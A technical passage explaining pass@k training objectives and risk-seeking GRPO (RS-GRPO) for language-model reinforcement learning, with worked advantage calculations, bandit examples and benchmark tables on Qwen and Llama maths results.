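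The share of strategies kept was a better guide, with a rank correlation with pass@64 of 0.81 across six methods for the smaller model and 1.0 across five for the larger one. There were very few comparisons, though, each from a single training run. A language model also classified whether the reasoning behind correct answers was valid, although people checked a sample of its classifications. For now, it makes sense to track entropy because it takes little compute to measure, but to use pass@k and the variety of correct solutions to judge whether exploration is working.

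### Training for the best of several answers

A designer who cares about pass@k can make it the objective. Its gradient for one question is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 4, this weight is 2.9 when the model solves the question 10% of the time and 0.004 when it solves it 90% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard questions, which is a form of risk-seeking, as the running example shows. An arm that wins 45% of the time is worse than the safe arm on a single pull, but the better of two pulls averages 0.70, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm.

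Programs usually estimate pass@k from n answers by calculating the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, for example, the estimate of pass@4 is 0.45. *POPE* (2026), which tried pass@k training on hard problems, uses this kind of unbiased estimate.

Pass@k training also changes the effect of a KL penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy has the same form as before, but with an effective coefficient of

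c/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)),

where p* is the success rate of that best policy. The penalty becomes stronger as the model gets better at the question. With c = 0.5 and k = 8, a question with a starting success rate of 0.1% can reach 15%, compared with 0.7% under the ordinary objective. A question that starts at 10% reaches only 30% instead of 45%.

Pass@k training can lower average pass@1, even though raising one always raises the other on a single question. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this happens because an update that helps with one question may harm another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 12% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 85%. Average pass@1 falls by 1.5 percentage points, but average pass@4 rises by nearly 3 because the model still almost always solves the easy question within four attempts.

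### Risk-seeking GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use entropic risk instead. For each question, their method, RS-GRPO, maximises the entropic score (1/β) log E[exp(β × reward)] with a positive β. As β grows from 0, this score moves from the average reward towards the reward of the best answer the model can produce. Differentiating it gives a new advantage for each answer,

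(1/β) × (exp(β × reward)/group average of exp(β × reward) − 1),

which replaces the usual one while the rest of GRPO stays the same.

In a group of 16 answers with one correct and β = 2, the exponential is 7.39 for the correct answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the group average is 1.40. The correct answer's advantage is ½(7.39/1.40 − 1) = 2.14, and each wrong answer's is ½(1/1.40 − 1) = −0.14. With β near 0, they would be 0.94 and −0.06, so raising β to 2 multiplies both by 2.28. When rewards are only 0 or 1, β multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much weight each question gets but not which answers to that question are reinforced. The table gives the sum of the absolute values of all 16 advantages.

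| Correct answers in the group | β near 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 of 16 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 15 of 16 | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

At β = 2, a nearly unsolved question counts five times as much as a nearly solved one, but in several pass@k methods a question stops counting once its success rate passes a threshold, such as 75% when k = 4 and the model samples 16 answers per question. Under RS-GRPO, the model still learns nothing from a group with no correct answers.

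When rewards can take more than two values, β also changes which answers gain probability. Jiang and colleagues show this on a bandit with 100 arms and fixed rewards. The best arm gives 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated on another peak that gives 0.6. The policy stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more.

An example with three arms shows why. Suppose the policy chooses an arm worth 0.6 with probability 90%, one worth 0 with probability 9% and one worth 1 with probability 1%. The mean reward is 0.55, so ordinary training reinforces the 0.6 arm as well as the best arm, and the 0.6 arm gains more because the policy chooses it so often. One average update with a step size of 1 lowers the best arm's probability from 1% to 0.969%. With β = 4, the update instead raises it slightly, to 1.003%. With β = 12, it rises to 1.086% because the 0.6 arm has a negative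 advantage.

With β = 100, however, it rises only to 1.018%, because the factor 1/β shrinks the advantages once the best arm dominates the exponential. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a single update, a large enough β always makes the best arm more likely, but beyond some point a larger β makes the gain smaller. In their 100-arm test, very large values also slowed learning.

A risk-seeking bandit agent keeps overvaluing gambles even after it has learned the odds. This is mostly not a problem when training a language model on maths, because the checker gives the same answer the same score every time, and a model that always answers correctly gets the highest possible score at every β. Risk-seeking can still make the model neglect easy questions in favour of hard ones.

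Jiang and colleagues tested RS-GRPO on five models. (They give the number as six in the main text but name only five, which matches the abstract.) The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32 on six maths benchmarks for three of the models, with β = 2.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
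| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by 1.6 to 5 percentage points over GRPO, and pass@1 stayed about the same or rose by up to 2.6 points. On the 7B model trained on DeepMath, 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved were now solved at least some of the time, while 3% went from being solved at least some of the time to never being solved. But some problems that GRPO always solved were solved slightly less reliably, which limited the gain in pass@1.

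The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, show the limits of the method. In a separate test with β = 8 and up to 1,024 attempts, RS-GRPO outperformed the starting model on several Qwen models, where GRPO had fallen behind it. On these two, RS-GRPO beat GRPO but not the starting model when the number of attempts was large. On MATH500, Llama's pass@32 fell from 89.6% to 78.4% with GRPO and to 83.8% with RS-GRPO, so risk-seeking reduced the loss of coverage but did not prevent it.

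RS-GRPO isn't clearly better than pass@k training either. On the 7B model with DeepMath data, two pass@k methods reached pass@32 scores of 51.0% and 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for RS-GRPO, but had lower pass@1. A third pass@k method, by Walder and Karkhanis, did poorly on the 1.5B model. Jiang and colleagues attribute its rapid loss of entropy to its advantages never being negative. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version of this method whose advantages average zero.

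Jiang and colleagues tried β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 gave the best balance between pass@1 and pass@32. With larger values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly. Entropy was lowest at β = 0 but didn't rise steadily with β, which is further evidence that it is an imperfect measure of exploration. They also tried starting with a high β and lowering it, switching to ordinary GRPO partway through, and using a larger β for harder questions. None of these gave a higher pass@1 than a fixed β of 2.
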